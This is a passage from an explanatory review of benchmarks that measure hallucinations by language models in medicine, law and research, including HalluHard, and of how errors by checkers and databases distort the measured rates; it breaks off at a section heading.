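| A PubMed address | The title | A real paper on malnutrition after a stroke | A title about coronavirus infection among women giving birth in Philadelphia |

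Falcon 40B had the highest average on these tests, and Pal and colleagues say it outperformed OpenAI's models. However, it scored exactly 40.46% on three of the four, and other models got the same score on some of them. In the published examples, Falcon answered "unknown" to both the real title and the study of the undead. The most likely explanation is that about 40% of the items in those three tests are traps and Falcon answered "unknown" to nearly everything, in which case a model can rank first without recalling any papers.

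The scoring also counts "unknown" as a wrong answer when the paper is real, so a model loses as many points for that answer as for a made-up address, although only the made-up address misinforms the user.

### Planted errors

In a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*, Omar and colleagues put a fabricated detail into otherwise ordinary clinical cases and checked whether models elaborated on it. A single made-up term was enough for chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1 to produce convincing but false medical information, according to MedCity News' *Popular AI Chatbots Are Spreading False Medical Info, Mount Sinai Researchers Say* (2025).

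*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such experiments, classes this one as unlike real-world use because the researchers misrepresented the cases on purpose. The experiment's results are therefore not a good estimate of the error rate in a clinic. The weakness could still matter there, because patients misremember the names of drugs and doctors mistype the names of tests. A chatbot that describes a non-existent drug misleads the patient even if the wrong name was an accident.

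In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without search. Of these, 20 are direct questions about something that does not exist. Another 25 are realistic clinical questions with one fabricated detail, such as a non-existent bracket system named among real ones. The other 55 contain nothing false.

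Planted errors reduce the need for expert judges. For example, any detailed description of a non-existent orthodontic bracket system is wrong. This is useful because experts often disagree. Allaf and Ozcan cite a comparison of chatbots in which the three orthodontists who set the standard agreed only moderately (kappa 0.49).

Their rule for spotting such descriptions is crude, however. An answer counts as elaborating on the fabrication if it has at least 500 characters and contains none of 36 phrases that express doubt. An answer that described the imaginary brackets at length would not be counted if it used one of those phrases about something else.

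### Grading errors by the harm they could do

Allaf and Ozcan sorted the errors by what might happen if a clinician acted on them. One answer can contain errors of several kinds.

| Type of error | Example | Share of 500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Any hallucination | | 89.8% |
| Makes the answer harder to check | A citation that the checking program could not find | 84.0% |
| Could waste time or money | A description of a bracket system that does not exist | 19.6% |
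| Could change a treatment decision | A made-up clinical protocol presented as real | 13.0% |

The top figure, 89.8%, depends mostly on citations. It includes every answer with a citation that the program could not verify, even if the lookup itself failed. Counting a citation only when the search finished and found nothing lowers the figure to 74.2%.

The models' overall hallucination rates ranged from 73% to 100%, but their rates of errors that could change treatment ranged only from 10% to 16%, and no two models differed significantly. Ranking the models by overall rate would therefore mainly compare how they cite sources.

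The true share of answers with a dangerous error could be well above 13%, even on these questions. The program looked for made-up protocols only in answers to the 45 questions with a planted error. In the other answers, an error could reach the most serious category only if it matched one of four outdated clinical claims or involved a number that two orthodontists judged to be wrong. A wrong treatment recommendation for an ordinary patient would normally have gone undetected if it didn't include a number.

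Serious errors also clustered on particular questions. The intra-class correlation, which would be 1 if all five models always failed the same questions, was 0.83 for errors that could change treatment and 0.07 for hallucinations of any kind. Replacing a few questions could therefore change the 13% figure considerably, whichever models were tested.

Allaf and Ozcan chose the categories themselves after their main analysis and describe them as exploratory. Normand and colleagues adapted a World Health Organization scale that runs from no harm to death. An experienced clinician graded each failure by the likely outcome if someone followed the model's recommendation without further review. This assumption makes the grades comparable, but they don't account for a pharmacist or nurse who might catch the mistake.

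### Recognising a false answer

*MedHallu* (2025) tests whether models can detect hallucinated answers, rather than whether they produce them. It pairs 10,000 medical questions with hallucinated answers. Models had most difficulty with answers that were close to the truth. General-purpose models given relevant medical information could do better than models with extra medical training. Letting models reply "not sure" improved precision, the share of flagged answers that are false, but someone then has to deal with the undecided cases.

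As with other detection tests, these scores do not measure how often a model hallucinates, because the benchmark's designers supplied the false answers. Two models could each recognise 80% of those answers even if one gave false information to one patient in fifty and the other to one in five.

### Consultation notes and case reports

When a model writes up a consultation, evaluators can check the note against what the doctor and patient said. Asgari and colleagues developed CREOLA, a method for doing this, in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. Clinicians label hallucinations in each sentence of the note, look for omissions and grade the severity of each error. According to Normand and colleagues, the study found that hallucinations were far more likely than omissions to be clinically significant.

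That finding is about how serious a typical error is, and omissions could still do more harm in total if they were common enough. Suppose a set of notes contains 10 hallucinations, 4 of them serious, and 60 omissions, 6 of them serious. A hallucination is then four times as likely as an omission to be serious, but omissions account for 6 of the 10 serious errors.

If a note says the patient does not smoke when nobody mentioned smoking, the statement may still be true, but the doctor who signs the note cannot tell from the conversation.

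Published case reports are easier to obtain than consultations. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) took 20 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* for *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*. In the first version of their paper, five models had to put the events of each case in order, interpret the laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. Seven annotators with medical training marked the hallucinations and graded each from 0 (no risk) to 5 (catastrophic), on a scale adapted from Asgari and colleagues.

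GPT-4o had hallucination rates of 25% for the order of events, 19% for laboratory results and 22% for diagnoses. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had rates of 0.5% or less for the first two tasks and zero for diagnoses. With 20 answers, the lowest possible rate above zero is 5%, so the rates are presumably shares of something smaller, such as individual statements.

The annotators often disagreed. Their labels scored 0.27 for the type of hallucination and 0.35 for the level of risk on an index of overlap where 1 means perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues call this agreement moderate, but it seems weaker than that.

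In one case, GPT-4o wrote a timeline for a patient with weak legs, loose teeth and bruising. One annotator objected that it left out a gastric bypass operation six years earlier, which was crucial to the diagnosis. Another thought the content was accurate but the timeline did not account for two visits to the doctor. A third found that it placed findings from the clinic and the emergency department at the wrong times. Only the third objection clearly describes a false statement, though the missing operation may have been the most dangerous fault.

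### General-purpose and medical models

In the revised version of their paper, Kim and colleagues compare 11 models on seven tasks. The median share of hallucination-free responses was 76.6% for general-purpose models and 51.3% for models with specialised medical training.

The two groups may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that medical training makes a model less reliable. In the first version, the medical models included MedAlpaca and PMC-LLaMA, both built from early Llama models, while the general-purpose group included much newer models, such as o1-preview and Gemini 2.0. To isolate the effect of medical training, researchers would have to test the same model before and after it.

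The first version took its questions from Med-HALT, which counts any wrong choice as a hallucination, so a "hallucination-free" response is a correct one. Asking models to think step by step improved their results fairly consistently. Web search helped Gemini 2.0 Thinking but made less difference to o3-mini and DeepSeek R1.

### Whether the remaining errors are failures of reasoning

For the revised version, physicians audited the remaining hallucinations and attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or time rather than to missing knowledge. If most errors are of this kind, giving a model more medical facts will not remove them.

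Normand and colleagues found an even larger share in real records. They had GPT-OSS-120B, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, review the medication of 277 patients of Britain's National Health Service. The model flagged every patient who had a problem and wrongly flagged about 17% of those who did not. It correctly identified all the problems and proposed the right remedy for only 47% of patients. The researchers classed 86% of the 178 failures they counted as contextual reasoning errors and 14% as factual errors.

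Many of the reasoning errors involved applying a standard guideline without adjusting it to the patient. But the 86% also includes misunderstandings of how healthcare works in practice, which could equally count as missing knowledge of the health service rather than of drugs. Only one clinician graded the model's reviews, and another might have classified the errors differently.

In *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025), two neurologists classified 100 wrong answers from a test on brain images. They attributed 51% to reasoning errors, 27% to the model misreading something in the image, 13% to it describing a finding that was not there, and 9% to missing medical knowledge.

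Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ClinHallu*, reached a different result with 7,031 questions about medical images. Each model describes the image, recalls the relevant medical knowledge and then combines the two. To test the second step fairly, the researchers give the model a correct description of the image, and for the third they also supply the correct knowledge.

| Model | Errors in describing the image | Errors in recalling knowledge | Errors in combining them |
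|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.8% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 47.2% | 12.5% | 4.7% |
| MedGemma 4B, a medical model | 51.1% | 33.4% | 30.5% |

All 11 models tested had their highest average rate in the first column and their lowest in the last, so errors of knowledge were more common than errors of reasoning.

Part of the difference comes from the method. Yang and colleagues count a reasoning error only if the model still goes wrong when given the correct description and knowledge. A neurologist reading a finished answer may blame the reasoning without knowing whether better information would have prevented the error. The questions differ too, since reviewing years of prescriptions calls for more judgement than identifying the type of scan. In addition, one Qwen model wrote the correct steps for ClinHallu and another judged the answers, and several of the tested models belong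 to the same family.

The evidence therefore supports Kim and colleagues' claim for long patient records, but not for medical questions of every kind.

Not all reasoning failures are factual hallucinations either. Suppose a record shows that a patient's fatigue began in March and she started a new drug in May. A model that says the drug caused the fatigue to begin has reasoned badly about time and made a false statement. If the model instead describes a guideline correctly and recommends following it, without considering that the patient is frail and near the end of her life, the advice may be harmful even though every statement in it is true. Kim and colleagues' first version would cover both cases, because it defines a medical hallucination as any misleading medical content. Under the narrower definition, only the first case would count, and a benchmark would need a separate measure for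 bad advice.

### Medical chatbots on the web and reports from users

Patients may use a customised chatbot rather than a model researchers usually test. OpenAI's GPT Store lets anyone publish a version of ChatGPT with its own name and instructions. In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) found 6,233 medical chatbots there in January 2026 and tested 1,500, including the 1,000 with the most conversations. They asked each chatbot five times about a clinical scenario from a set of exam questions and scored the answers automatically.

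Between 25% and 30% of the chatbots scored below 0.8 on a factual accuracy scale that runs up to 1. These percentages don't measure how many answers were false. Repeating one scenario shows how much a chatbot's answers vary, but not how it would handle other illnesses.

Among the 1,000 most used chatbots, the number of conversations had almost no correlation with the accuracy score (−0.03). Ratings gave users little help either, since 91% of the medical chatbots in the store had none. Ten openly available medical models did much worse than the chatbots in the store. The best of the ten scored 0.65, while the store's chatbots averaged 0.92. All ten models date from 2022 to 2024, so their age may explain much of the gap.

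Kim and colleagues surveyed 75 professionals in late 2024, including 23 physicians and 29 medical researchers, about their experience with hallucinations. The first version of the paper reports that 37 had encountered them, but it also records 38 mentions of hallucinations in literature reviews alone, so the real number was probably higher. Respondents also mentioned hallucinations in diagnosis (15) and treatment recommendations (13).

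Fifty-one respondents said they checked doubtful output against other sources. Of the 59 who rated the effect of hallucinations on their work, 7 called it high or very high. The survey covers only errors that respondents noticed, and this small, mostly highly educated group may notice more than patients would.

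## Long conversations with required citations: HalluHard across all three domains

The rates from the legal, academic and medical tests above are not directly comparable. Magesh and colleagues report a share of answers, Topaz and colleagues report a share of references, and each team tested different models on questions of different difficulty. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test the same models in law, research and medicine with nearly the same procedure. A fourth part of the benchmark covers programming, which they score by a different rule. The figures below exclude programming unless otherwise noted.

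The other motive was that older tests had become too easy. GPT-5-thinking with web search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right, which leaves little room for improvement because about 3% of the items are faulty. On LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, the GPT-5 models hallucinate on about 1% of claims even without search. On HalluHard, GPT-5-thinking without search has an average hallucination rate of 73% across the three domains.

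### Questions, follow-ups and the demand for citations

Each domain has 250 seed questions, which open a conversation. Domain experts reviewed them all.

| Domain | Source of the questions | Example, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Magesh and colleagues' questions, plus 50 that a language model wrote from past California bar exams | Can a witness testify that, the night before an assault, the accused spoke of leaving to visit his mother 1,000 miles away? |
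| Research | Abstracts of papers on the preprint server arXiv, none later than 2023 | How do survival analysis methods handle people whose survival time is only partly known? |
| Medicine | Guidelines available before 2023, such as those from the British body NICE | What do authoritative guidelines say about protein kinase inhibitors in cancer treatment? |

Fan and colleagues took from the existing legal set four kinds of question that invite open-ended answers, and left out the false-premise questions. GPT-5-mini wrote the research and medical questions. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. A question based on an obscure paper isn't necessarily obscure, though. The survival analysis question names no paper, and a model could answer it from any good textbook.

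A second language model writes the user's follow-up questions. Its instructions are to write specific questions that build on the conversation so far and that a practitioner or student might ask. Each conversation has two follow-ups, and so three answers. Because the follow-ups depend on earlier answers, only the seed question is the same for every model tested, and a model that raises a difficult point may have to answer a difficult question about it. Real conversations also work this way, but it makes comparisons between models less exact.

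Every question, including the follow-ups, ends with an instruction to cite sources. In the legal version, the model must cite cases and statutes down to the page or section and end every sentence that relies on a source with a citation. Models without search get the same kind of instruction, so they must cite from memory.

Like HalluLens, Fan and colleagues judge hallucinations against the prompt and the training data. They wanted citations partly because outsiders cannot search the training data of most models. HalluLens gets around this by building questions from Wikipedia articles, which nearly every model has presumably learned. Fan and colleagues object that a model may draw on another source in a long answer, so a conflict with Wikipedia does not prove a conflict with the training data. If the model names its source, a checker can open it. Fan and colleagues write that models must supply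 word-for-word quotations, but the instruction they print for legal questions asks only for precise citations.

A matching source is still weak evidence of where the model got a fact. The model might have learned the fact from a news report and then cited the best-known paper on the subject. This hardly matters to the reader of the answer, as long as the paper supports the claim.

### One claim from extraction to verdict

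The false claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" comes from a sample conversation on Fan and colleagues' project website. The user asks for a straightforward test of hallucination, and the reply recommends SimpleQA and cites the paper by Wei and colleagues.

A language model first extracts the claim together with its citation. It skips statements without a source, sources mentioned without a statement, and expressions of uncertainty. Another model then writes a search query, receives five results from Google through a service called Serper, and decides whether they are enough to judge the claim. If they aren't, it writes a better query, for up to five rounds. In each round the program can also download the full text of promising sources, typically up to two web pages and one PDF.

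The program cuts the downloaded text into blocks and keeps those closest in meaning to the claim, up to about 1,500 words. GPT-5-mini reads these and gives one verdict on the claim's reference and another on its content. The SimpleQA claim passes on its reference but fails on its content, and either failure is enough to count a claim as hallucinated. If GPT-5-mini can't decide, the claim goes to a model that runs its own web searches.

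The full text matters when the evidence is deep inside a document. One claim was about how leptoquarks, a type of hypothetical particle, affect a rare decay. SAFE, the checking program used with LongFact, reads only search engine snippets. It found a general review of the subject and marked the claim as unsupported. HalluHard's judge downloaded the review, found the relevant discussion and passed the claim. However, the judge still receives only a selection of the text, so it can fail a true claim if the selection omits the supporting passage. Human checkers agreed with its content verdicts 86% to 88% of the time.

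The hallucination rate for a domain is

H = (hallucinated claims) / (extracted claims that could be verified)

The judge's instructions for the legal domain are strict. A reference fails if its year or page number is wrong, and a description with several parts fails if the source doesn't support every part.

### Results in law, research and medicine

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Average of the three |
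|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 89.8% |
| GLM-4.7-thinking | 67.7% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 45.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 30.6% |

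Larger and newer models did better within each company's range. Only two of the 17 configurations in the main results had web search. Google's search service returned links that the judge could not open, and the openly available models had no built-in search.

Fan and colleagues put the hallucination rate at about 30% for both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking with search. That is right for Opus 4.5, but their four-domain average for GPT-5.2-thinking is 38.2%. Excluding programming, where its rate is 15.8%, raises that average to 45.7% and widens the gap between the two models from 8 percentage points to 15.

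Every model without search had a much lower hallucination rate in law than in the other two domains. This may be due to the questions rather than to models knowing more law than medicine. Many bar exam questions can be answered with a few famous rules and statutes, which are easy to cite from memory, whereas an answer on cancer drugs may need a dozen separate guidelines and papers. The results with search partly fit this explanation. When Opus 4.5 could search, its rates in research and medicine fell below its legal rate, and all three were within four points of one another. GPT-5.2-thinking also improved in research and medicine, but much less.

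In law, search made no measurable difference to GPT-5.2-thinking, whose hallucination rate was 33.5% without it and 35.6% with it. That two-point difference is well within the variation between runs. When Fan and colleagues tested GLM-4.7 at three temperatures, its legal rate was 67.7%, 64.6% and 69.4%, with no trend. Search lowered Opus 4.5's rate by almost 12 points on the same seed questions, so a search engine could find relevant material.

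### Real sources that do not support the claim

Fan and colleagues report reference failures and content failures separately for the research questions. They conclude that content failures are far more common, but part of the difference comes from the scoring. Under the printed instructions for the legal questions, the judge marks the content as failed whenever the reference fails, and Fan and colleagues describe the research instructions as similar. An invented paper would then count as both a reference failure and a content failure.

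The total includes every claim with either kind of failure. Subtracting the reference failures from it leaves the claims that cite a real source correctly but misreport what it contains:

| Model, research questions | Reference fails | Reference passes, content fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
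| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Content errors are still more common than bad references in every row, though only slightly for Opus 4.5 without search. Search removed most of the bad references for both models but barely reduced GPT-5.2-thinking's content errors. With search, about 46% of all that model's claims still cited a real source that does not support them. Citation checkers such as those tested in CiteAudit would not catch this kind of error.

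With search, the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims that had a content failure, among those whose reference passed, fell from 66% to 49%. But many more of its claims had a reference that passed, so the number with a content failure hardly changed. For Opus 4.5, the same share fell from 74% to 24%.

The rates are probably high partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model may therefore have only a paper's title and abstract and have to fill in the rest without a source. The judge can read the PDF and check those details against it.

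Claude also cited encyclopedic pages much more often than GPT, which more often cited research papers. An encyclopedia article is easier to report correctly than a specialised paper, and the score does not account for source quality, even though someone writing a literature review would need the papers. Opus 4.5's lead in research may therefore reflect its choice of sources as well as more careful reading.

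### Errors that carry over to later answers

In all three domains, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues think the models build on their own earlier mistakes, since each new answer is based on the whole conversation. As evidence, they counted how many of the incorrect references in a model's first answers to the research questions reappeared later.

| Model | Incorrect references in first answers | Repeated later | Share repeated |
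|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |

The table shows that some errors carry over, but it doesn't show that they cause most of the rise, because more than three-quarters of each model's incorrect references never reappeared. An early mistake could also lead to new errors that this count would miss, for instance if the simulated user asks for more detail about a paper that does not exist.

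The questions may also get harder as the conversation goes on. The simulated user has to be specific, so a conversation that starts with how survival analysis works may move on to the assumptions behind one method. In programming, hallucination rates fell over the three turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the questions narrowing from "build X" to "fix this function", which leaves less room for invention. If narrower questions explain that fall, they could also explain part of the rise elsewhere, since a narrow question about the literature requires rarer facts. Asking each follow-up again in a new conversation, without the earlier answers, would help separate the effect of harder questions from the effect of those answers.

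### More reasoning

Users can set how much GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 reason before answering. Fan and colleagues varied this setting on the legal questions, without search.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Different references cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 734 |
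| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,073 |

Some reasoning greatly reduced GPT-5.2's hallucination rate. At high effort, its rate is lower than the legal rate of any model in the main results, including those with search. Increasing effort beyond the first step had no consistent effect on GPT-5.2 and almost none on Opus 4.5. Reasoning did not help DeepSeek much, as its reasoning and non-reasoning versions averaged 77.5% and 78.5% across the three domains.

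Fan and colleagues suggest that models that reason more write longer answers with more references, and so run more risk of hallucinating. A longer answer gives more chances for at least one error, but it raises the error rate per claim only if the additional claims are less reliable than the rest. GPT-5.2 cited the most references at high reasoning effort and had its lowest hallucination rate there, so the explanation does not fit that model.

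### Obscure works and invented ones

High hallucination rates on long answers don't show whether models will invent anything at all or mainly struggle with details they have only partly learned. Fan and colleagues tested this separately with 350 short questions in seven groups of 50. Three groups covered obscure or fabricated facts in geography, history and science, such as the official elevation of the nonexistent Mount Everbriar.

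The other four groups allow a direct comparison between little-known items and invented ones. Two covered real works by lesser-known artists shown in local galleries and real papers with fewer than 50 citations. The other two covered invented artworks and invented papers. The questions came from the same templates, such as who created a work or what year a paper appeared, so only the item changed. One question asked for the DOI of a real study of people who donated plasma after having COVID-19, which had six citations. Another asked who wrote "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials", an invented paper.

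Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often on the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in the training data, so the model can detect that it has no information about it. An obscure real title may leave just enough of a trace to prompt a guess. They cite a similar finding from HalluLens, that models can often recognise things that don't exist. In Dahl and colleagues' much older test, GPT-4 also rejected nearly all invented cases while getting many details of real ones wrong.

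Invented titles may read differently from real ones, so a model could do well in this comparison by recognizing the style, without knowing which papers exist. The questions also ask directly about the item and nothing else. In Omar and colleagues' clinical cases, where a made-up term appeared among ordinary details, chatbots elaborated on it. Good results on direct questions about invented papers therefore don't show that a model would notice one in the middle of a long request.

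GPT-5.2-thinking abstained far more often than GPT-5.2, especially on obscure items, but the DeepSeek reasoning model abstained less often than its non-reasoning counterpart. All the models abstained much more often on these short questions than in the long conversations. A request for an essay with citations seems to give a model fewer natural places to abstain.

### What the percentages count

Opus 4.5's average of 71.5% without search includes correct statements for which the model cited the wrong source or gave the wrong year for the right one, so it is not the share of its statements about law, research and medicine that are false. The rates without search measure how well a model can write and reference an essay from memory. Few people would ask a model without search to reference every sentence, and Naser's test suggests that models rarely volunteer references. Someone using a research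 assistant connected to the web would get results closer to the rates with search.

HalluHard's hallucination rate leaves out false statements that have no citation. Suppose an answer contains eight cited claims, two of which fail, and four uncited claims, all false. Its rate is 2/8, or 25%, although half of its twelve claims are bad. Models are told to cite every sentence that relies on a source, which makes such gaps less likely, but they do not always follow instructions. Magesh and colleagues noticed one legal tool stating overruled law without naming the case, and HalluHard's extraction step would skip a sentence like that.

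To save money, Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the 250 seed questions in each domain and judged up to five randomly chosen claims per answer. That makes at most

100 conversations × 3 answers × 5 claims = 1,500 claims

for each model and domain. If the claims were independent, a rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points either way. Claims in the same conversation share a topic and often a source, so the real margin is wider.

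The limit of five also gives a short answer nearly the same weight as a long one. In ten research answers that people checked by hand, the program found 128 claims, or about 13 per answer. At Opus 4.5's rate with search, an answer of that length would contain about four unsupported claims and one with 26 claims would contain about eight, but both would get the same score.

Fan and colleagues say that sampling a fixed number of claims keeps the comparison fair between models that write long answers and those that write short ones. Sampling does stop long answers from dominating the average, but it doesn't reward completeness, so a model could still lower its hallucination rate by making a few safe claims and leaving out the difficult part of the question.

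The rate is also broader than HalluHard's definition of hallucination, which is meant to exclude search errors, outdated training data and faulty reasoning. The judge is given only a claim and its source, so it cannot distinguish invented details from misread pages or bad inferences, and it counts all three as failures.

HalluHard can, however, miss errors in the source itself. If a model accurately reports a guideline that its publisher has since withdrawn, the claim counts as supported because the reference exists and the content matches, even though a doctor who followed the guideline would be giving outdated treatment.

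## How answers are checked, and how checking errors change the result

A hallucination rate is calculated from a checker's verdicts, and checkers miss some false answers and flag some true ones. Benchmarks mostly use four methods of checking, which fail in different ways.

| Method | Example | False answers it can miss | True answers it can flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference answer | SimpleQA | Errors outside the one fact compared | Correct answers that differ from a faulty reference |
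| Expert grading | The test of Lexis+ AI and Westlaw | Errors in details nobody looked up | Paraphrases that a strict expert rejects |
| Lookup in a database | Tests for invented papers and cases | Real sources that do not support the claim | Real sources missing from the database |
| Model judge with search | HalluHard | Plausible additions to what the source contains | Claims whose evidence the search did not find |

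### Faulty reference answers

Faulty reference answers lower the score of even a perfect model. An estimated 3% of SimpleQA's items are faulty, so a model that always gave the true answer would score around 97%. If every faulty item counted against GPT-5-thinking with web search, its error rate on the sound questions would be about 2%, not the 4.9% its score implies. The faulty items make little difference to the error rate of a model that gets most questions wrong.

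A score well above 97% might not reflect greater accuracy, because the model could have memorized the answer key or relied on the same mistaken web page as the person who wrote the question.

Labels reused from an older benchmark can be wrong too. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reused 300 model answers from Dahl and colleagues' study, all about the central holdings of American cases. The original labels came from that study's test for contradictions, which misses errors that a model repeats consistently. Liu and colleagues looked up all 300 cases in Westlaw, corrected the labels and found 42 answers free of hallucinations.

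### Experts who disagree

Experts can grade open-ended answers that have no single reference answer, but the work is slow. To validate HalluHard's judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates extract and check the roughly 120 claims in ten answers to research questions, which took around ten hours.

The two annotators agreed on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the content verdicts. Some disagreements arose because one annotator missed a detail that the other checked. Others concerned citations that gave only an author and a year, where one annotator would accept a plausible match and the other would decide that the paper was about something else. On content, one wanted the source to use the claim's own terms, while the other accepted the same idea in different words. Both standards are reasonable, but the stricter one produces a higher hallucination rate.

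HalluHard's extraction program also found three valid claims that both annotators had missed and four that one of them had missed. A model judge can therefore be right when it disagrees with experts.

### One set of answers, two databases

A database lookup needs no experts, but its result depends on what the database contains. Ovcharov (2026) measured this effect in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* by checking the same answers against two versions of one database.

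Ovcharov asked four models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and collected 400 responses. A program extracted every reference to an article of the constitution or of 16 legal codes, then looked up each article in a citation graph, a record of which articles Ukrainian court decisions cite. A reference counted as a hallucination if no recorded decision cited that article.

The first graph, from May 2026, was sparse, with about 467,000 citation records. Ten weeks later, a routine update had produced a dense graph with 331 million records from 58 million decisions. The table shows the average share of a response's citations that were missing from each graph.

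| Model | Missing from the sparse graph | Missing from the dense graph |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 17.7% | 0.2% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 17.8% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 20.9% | 1.1% |

The apparent hallucination rate fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1% although not a word of the responses had changed. The sparse graph lacked many articles that courts seldom cite. If a graph contains a random share p of all citation records, an article with k records in the full set appears in it with probability

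1 − (1 − p)^k

The sparse graph had about 0.14% of the records in the dense one. At that share, an article that courts had cited 5,000 times would almost certainly be in the graph, but one cited 100 times would have only a 13% chance. Ovcharov simulated sparse graphs in this way, using no information about the models' quality, and the simulated scores were within 0.018 of the real ones on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. All four models came within 0.05 of their final scores only when the graph had about 9.6 million records, 20 times as many as the sparse graph.

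Ovcharov used a separate register of legislation to find out which graph was right. The sparse graph had flagged 54 different citations by LEX Chat, a legal chatbot from Ovcharov's own company, and all 54 were real. They included six consecutive Customs Code articles on customs offences, which LEX Chat had cited in answer to a question on that subject. LEX Chat was a fifth system, and its answers were not among the 400 responses. Ovcharov excluded it from the comparison because it searches the same court decisions that were used to build the graph, which gives it an unfair advantage.

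The evidence for the other four models comes from the dense graph, which lacked only four of the articles they cited. Two were fabricated, Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193 and Article 1522 of a Civil Code that ends at Article 1308. The third was a real article of the Labour Code that no recorded decision had cited. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, also from the Labour Code. It may have been repealed, in which case the model cited outdated law rather than inventing an article.

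Each model had one citation missing from the dense graph. Their rates still differ, at 1.1% for Nova Lite and 0.1% for Nova Pro, because the score is an average over responses, and a missing citation counts for more in a response with fewer citations. The models' ranking also differed between the graphs, but neither ranking was reliable. When Ovcharov resampled the 100 questions 5,000 times, no pair of models differed significantly at any graph size.

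Ovcharov concludes that this kind of check cannot be both accurate and able to rank models. A larger set of questions might separate the models, but their scores can differ only slightly when nearly every cited article exists. The result may not apply to case law, since the models that took the Japanese bar exam cited precedents far less accurately than statutes. The dense graph is also somewhat too lenient, because a program built it from the text of decisions and it includes constitutional articles with impossible numbers.

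An earlier version of the study reported the sparse results as genuine hallucination rates. The rates looked credible partly because they were close to the 17–33% that Magesh and colleagues found for American legal tools, although that figure measures something different.

Using more than one database reduces the problem. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues had eight successive ChatGPT models write legal documents from 92 prompts. They looked up more than 8,000 case citations in both Westlaw and CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions. The share that matched no real case, or matched a case with a different name, fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.2% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. An incomplete database could easily have produced enough false alarms to hide a rate as low as 1.2%.

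### Judges that search the web

LongFact's checking program, SAFE, splits an answer into atomic claims and has a language model check each one using Google. The model writes a query and reads the snippets in the search results, repeating this for five rounds in all before deciding whether the results support the claim. The method works well for facts stated in a single encyclopedia sentence, but it can reject a true claim if the evidence is in a table or footnote, and accept a false one if a snippet is ambiguous.

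HalluHard's judge also opens the sources and reads parts of the full text. Fan and colleagues compared both methods, as well as an OpenAI model using its own web search, against the two postgraduates' consensus.

| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One postgraduate with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with their consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
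| OpenAI model with their consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with their consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |

On content, HalluHard's judge and SAFE differ by about seven claims out of 120, all from ten answers in one domain. This is weak evidence that full text helps. Missing context explained only half of the cases in which HalluHard's judge was right and SAFE was wrong. In the other half, the two differed in how strictly they read the claim.

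The percentages in the last three rows fit a total of about 100 claims better than 120. The comparison may therefore leave out the claims on which the two postgraduates disagreed, which are some of the hardest cases.

HalluHard's judge is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. It rejected a reference because the article ended on page 645 and the citation gave 644. It also rejected a claim about the psychologist Carol Dweck's advice to let students struggle, because the answer had added sample questions for a physics class that are not in her book. But it accepted a general rule about puns that the court never stated in a trademark case about the name "Fish-Fri".

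In a second check, one person reviewed the judge's verdicts on 100 legal claims and agreed with 94% of the verdicts on references and 86% of those on content. These figures may be higher than they would have been if the reviewer had graded the claims independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Fan and colleagues report no similar check for the medical questions.

### From checking errors to a corrected rate

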